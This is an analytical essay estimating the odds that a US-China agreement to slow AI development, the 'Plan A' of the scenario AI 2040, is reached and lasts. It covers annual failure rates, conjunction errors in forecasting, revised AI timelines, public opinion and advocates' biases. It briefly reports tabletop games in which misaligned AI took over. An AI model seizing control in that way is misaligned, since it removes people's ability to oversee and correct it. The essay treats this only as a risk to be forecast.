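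If the risk were the same every year, a 48% chance of failure over ten years would mean about 6.3% a year. The deal in *AI 2040* has to last 11 years, so at that rate its chance of surviving would be about 49%. The real risk would probably be concentrated at moments such as a change of president. The project ran about ten games that began with an informal US-China agreement. These went much better on average, but roughly two of them ended with misaligned AI taking over. In those games, researchers made little progress on alignment while computing power was limited, and then a new American administration lifted the limits. In another game, researchers aligned the AIs, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

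Cheating is a separate risk. *AI 2040* puts the chance that a covert project wins at less than 10% in the case it describes, because the project would have to stay hidden and advance quickly enough. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog quoted this estimate and objected that China might run such a project anyway, since signing the deal would slow America down even if the project failed. That is a good reason to expect more attempts, but it doesn't make each attempt more likely to succeed. If there were a 50% chance that China tried and a 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, the overall risk would be 5%.

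### Why the 15% can't simply be multiplied in

Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at 15%. Multiplying the remaining 85% by the 52% chance that the deal lasts gives a 44% chance that the deal lasts and catastrophe is avoided, but only if catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the deal collapses. Kokotajlo's account of how Plan A could fail suggests that it isn't. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, probably early on. The second most worrying is that the deal breaks down and the race resumes. If the 15% covers both, multiplying counts some of the same failures twice.

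In 100 hypothetical worlds that adopt Plan A, the deal collapses or is badly weakened in 48, and 15 suffer a catastrophe. If all 15 catastrophes follow a collapse, the deal lasts without a catastrophe in 52 worlds. If all 15 happen while the deal is intact, that number falls to 37. With a 5% to 20% chance of reaching a deal, the overall chance of a lasting deal without a catastrophe is about 2% to 10%. The uncertainty about whether there will be a deal affects this range much more than the uncertainty about how many catastrophes follow a collapse.

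The 15% also looks low beside the other estimates. Kokotajlo thinks a race is more likely than not to end badly, so if 48% of deals broke down and each breakdown restarted a race, more than 24% of deals would end in disaster, before counting mistakes by regulators. The estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because some of the 48% are deals that weaken without ending, and "total catastrophe" may mean something worse than losing control of AI. But the individual authors' estimates for an AI takeover under Plan A, 19% to 30%, fit the rest of their numbers better.

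### How chains of events mislead

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured how much added detail can inflate professional forecasters' estimates. They described the experiment the next year in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, since it also requires an invasion, but the second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, at 0.47% against 0.14%.

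The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it. A scenario that describes the election, the president's speech and the first inspectors arriving makes an agreement easier to imagine in the same way. One remedy is to estimate the probability of the agreement alone before reading the story. For example, a reader could first estimate how likely it is that both governments will have accepted binding, inspected limits on AI training by the end of 2029.

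Splitting an event into steps can cause the opposite mistake, a probability that is too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list steps that they consider necessary for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and multiply the probabilities. The method is sound if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The second condition is easy to forget. Ten steps at 60% each give a total of 0.6%, but if each step is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 35%.

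The same problem affects estimates for Plan A. Kokotajlo calls three parts of it unlikely: a major deal with China, a rule that makes companies go significantly slower, and total research transparency. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each has a 25% chance when considered alone. If they were independent, all three would happen about 1.6% of the time. But a government that had signed a slowdown deal with China would almost certainly slow its own companies. If the chance of that were 90% given a deal, and the chance of transparency were 50% given the other two, the chance of all three would be about 11%. Two people who assign the same probability to each part could therefore differ sevenfold on the probability of the full plan.

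Marius Hobbhahn, whose reaction appears in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, first felt that too many improbable things had to go right, then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem. Tyler John felt the same way at first and still wants more nimble plans. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, replies that real history is full of unlikely events, so a scenario without any would be even less likely. His argument works for details that could be replaced, such as the choice of Mongolia for American data centres, but not for steps that have no substitute, such as the consent of both governments.

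### How much time forecasters think is left

Forecasts of AI progress affect these odds because a deal has to be reached before the systems it is meant to restrain are built. Kokotajlo has repeatedly changed his median date for the full automation of AI research, the date by which he gives it a 50% chance of having happened. According to the Lawfare interview, it was 2027 when the team began writing *AI 2027*, 2028 when they published it, and 2030 towards the end of 2025. By August 2026 it was back to about 2028.

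In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* shortened the forecasts again. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is roughly what these scenarios mean by superintelligence. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

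An expert panel gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the Hugging Face incident. It was also judging a different milestone, since AI might automate AI research while still falling short in some other profession, perhaps because companies have little data about the work. That could explain part of the twenty-year gap, but probably not all of it.

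The AI Futures Project has checked its earlier work against events. Hamamoto reports that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace that *AI 2027* had assumed, and that by August 2026 the team put the figure at 70% to 90%. The scenario's timeline was therefore too early, though not by decades. This record is some reason to trust the team's technical forecasts, but much weaker evidence of how well they judge Chinese or American politics.

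The deal in *AI 2040* begins in 2029 under a new president. If the November forecast is right, that is too late, because AI might be automating its own development two years earlier. An agreement made in time would have to come from the Trump administration, which has resisted a slowdown. The odds that the authors gave in July and August predate this update, so they don't take the new dates into account. The November forecast also assumes no substantial slowdown, so it describes futures in which coordination fails or comes too late.

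Suppose the chance of a serious US-China agreement is 4% each year. If that rate held, the chance of reaching one would be about 12% over three years and 56% over twenty, so a long wait for advanced AI would make an agreement much more likely to arrive in time. But the rate wouldn't stay the same. If alarming progress raised it to 10%, the chance over two years would be 19%, higher than over three years at 4%. Leaders who believed the panel's dates would have time to negotiate but little reason to accept inspections soon.

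Later dates also make an early deal harder to sustain. At the 6.3% annual risk of failure calculated above, a deal signed in 2029 would have about a 31% chance of surviving until 2047. Two decades might be better spent building up smaller agreements than trying to maintain a demanding one.

### What the public expects

An American president who wanted an agreement would have to explain its downsides to voters, most of whom may not see why it is urgent. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, from October 2026, compared the company's staff with American adults, both polled in August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about the future.

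These answers are about AI's capabilities, so they don't show whether respondents would support or oppose a treaty. A voter who doubts that AI will make great discoveries might still want it slowed because of jobs, while someone who expects such discoveries might want them sooner. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is also a poor guide to opinion, because its signatories chose to sign and their number doesn't show what share of AI employees, let alone of the public, agrees with them.

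Current opinion is also an uncertain guide to what voters would accept in a crisis. Kokotajlo says people in Washington have a good sense of what is politically possible now but a poor sense of what will be possible in a few years, once AI has changed more of the world. Sudden reversals have happened before. But if nobody can predict what will be feasible, that is a reason to distrust the authors' 3% estimate as much as an official's confident claim that something will never be feasible.

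### Why the people giving odds may be biased

Most of these numbers come from people who want the plan to succeed. Advocates have reason to give high odds, because officials seldom work on a hopeless proposal, or low ones, because modesty makes the rest of their case more credible. The authors' odds are at least low enough to be awkward for them. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo told Axios the team thinks it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. The five authors worked together for a year and share most of their assumptions, so their agreement that a race is more likely than Plan A is much weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be.

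Opponents have biases too, and adjectives without numbers can hide them. Friedman says that *AI 2040* is "not a plausible geopolitical scenario" and cites, among other admissions, its authors' estimate of 3% to 15%. The authors think the plan is worth pursuing at those odds, so they and Friedman may agree on the probability. Dario Amodei calls a pause "infeasible", which could mean a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance, and his company would lose business under a pause.

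An unlikely plan can be worth pursuing if success would make a large difference. Hamamoto reports Lifland's median estimates as a 42% chance of "a great future" under Plan A and 10% under Plan D. By those estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of a great future by about a third of a percentage point. Greenblatt similarly thinks Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for, and expects that a partial or clumsy version would still help. The argument depends entirely on a race being this dangerous, which many of the plan's critics dispute.

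It may never be clear which author had the better estimate. If no deal happens, an author who said 3% looks only slightly better than one who said 15%, because the first gave that outcome 97% and the second 85%. A deal would favour the second author, who gave it five times the probability, but it would be a single case. Forecasters usually show their skill over many questions, and the US and China will make very few decisions about whether to limit superintelligence. Questions about smaller steps would be more useful, such as whether the two governments will define an AI incident by June 2027, or whether inspectors from one country will visit a data centre in the other by 2029.

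Forecasts can also change what they predict. According to 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027* has had millions of readers, including Vice President Vance. Its authors would be delighted if the warning helped prove it wrong. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he hopes Plan A will serve as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals, which would make something like it more likely. Low odds could make a deal less likely. Officials who read that a deal has a 5% chance may put off paying for verification equipment, and then have nothing to offer when the other government becomes willing to talk.
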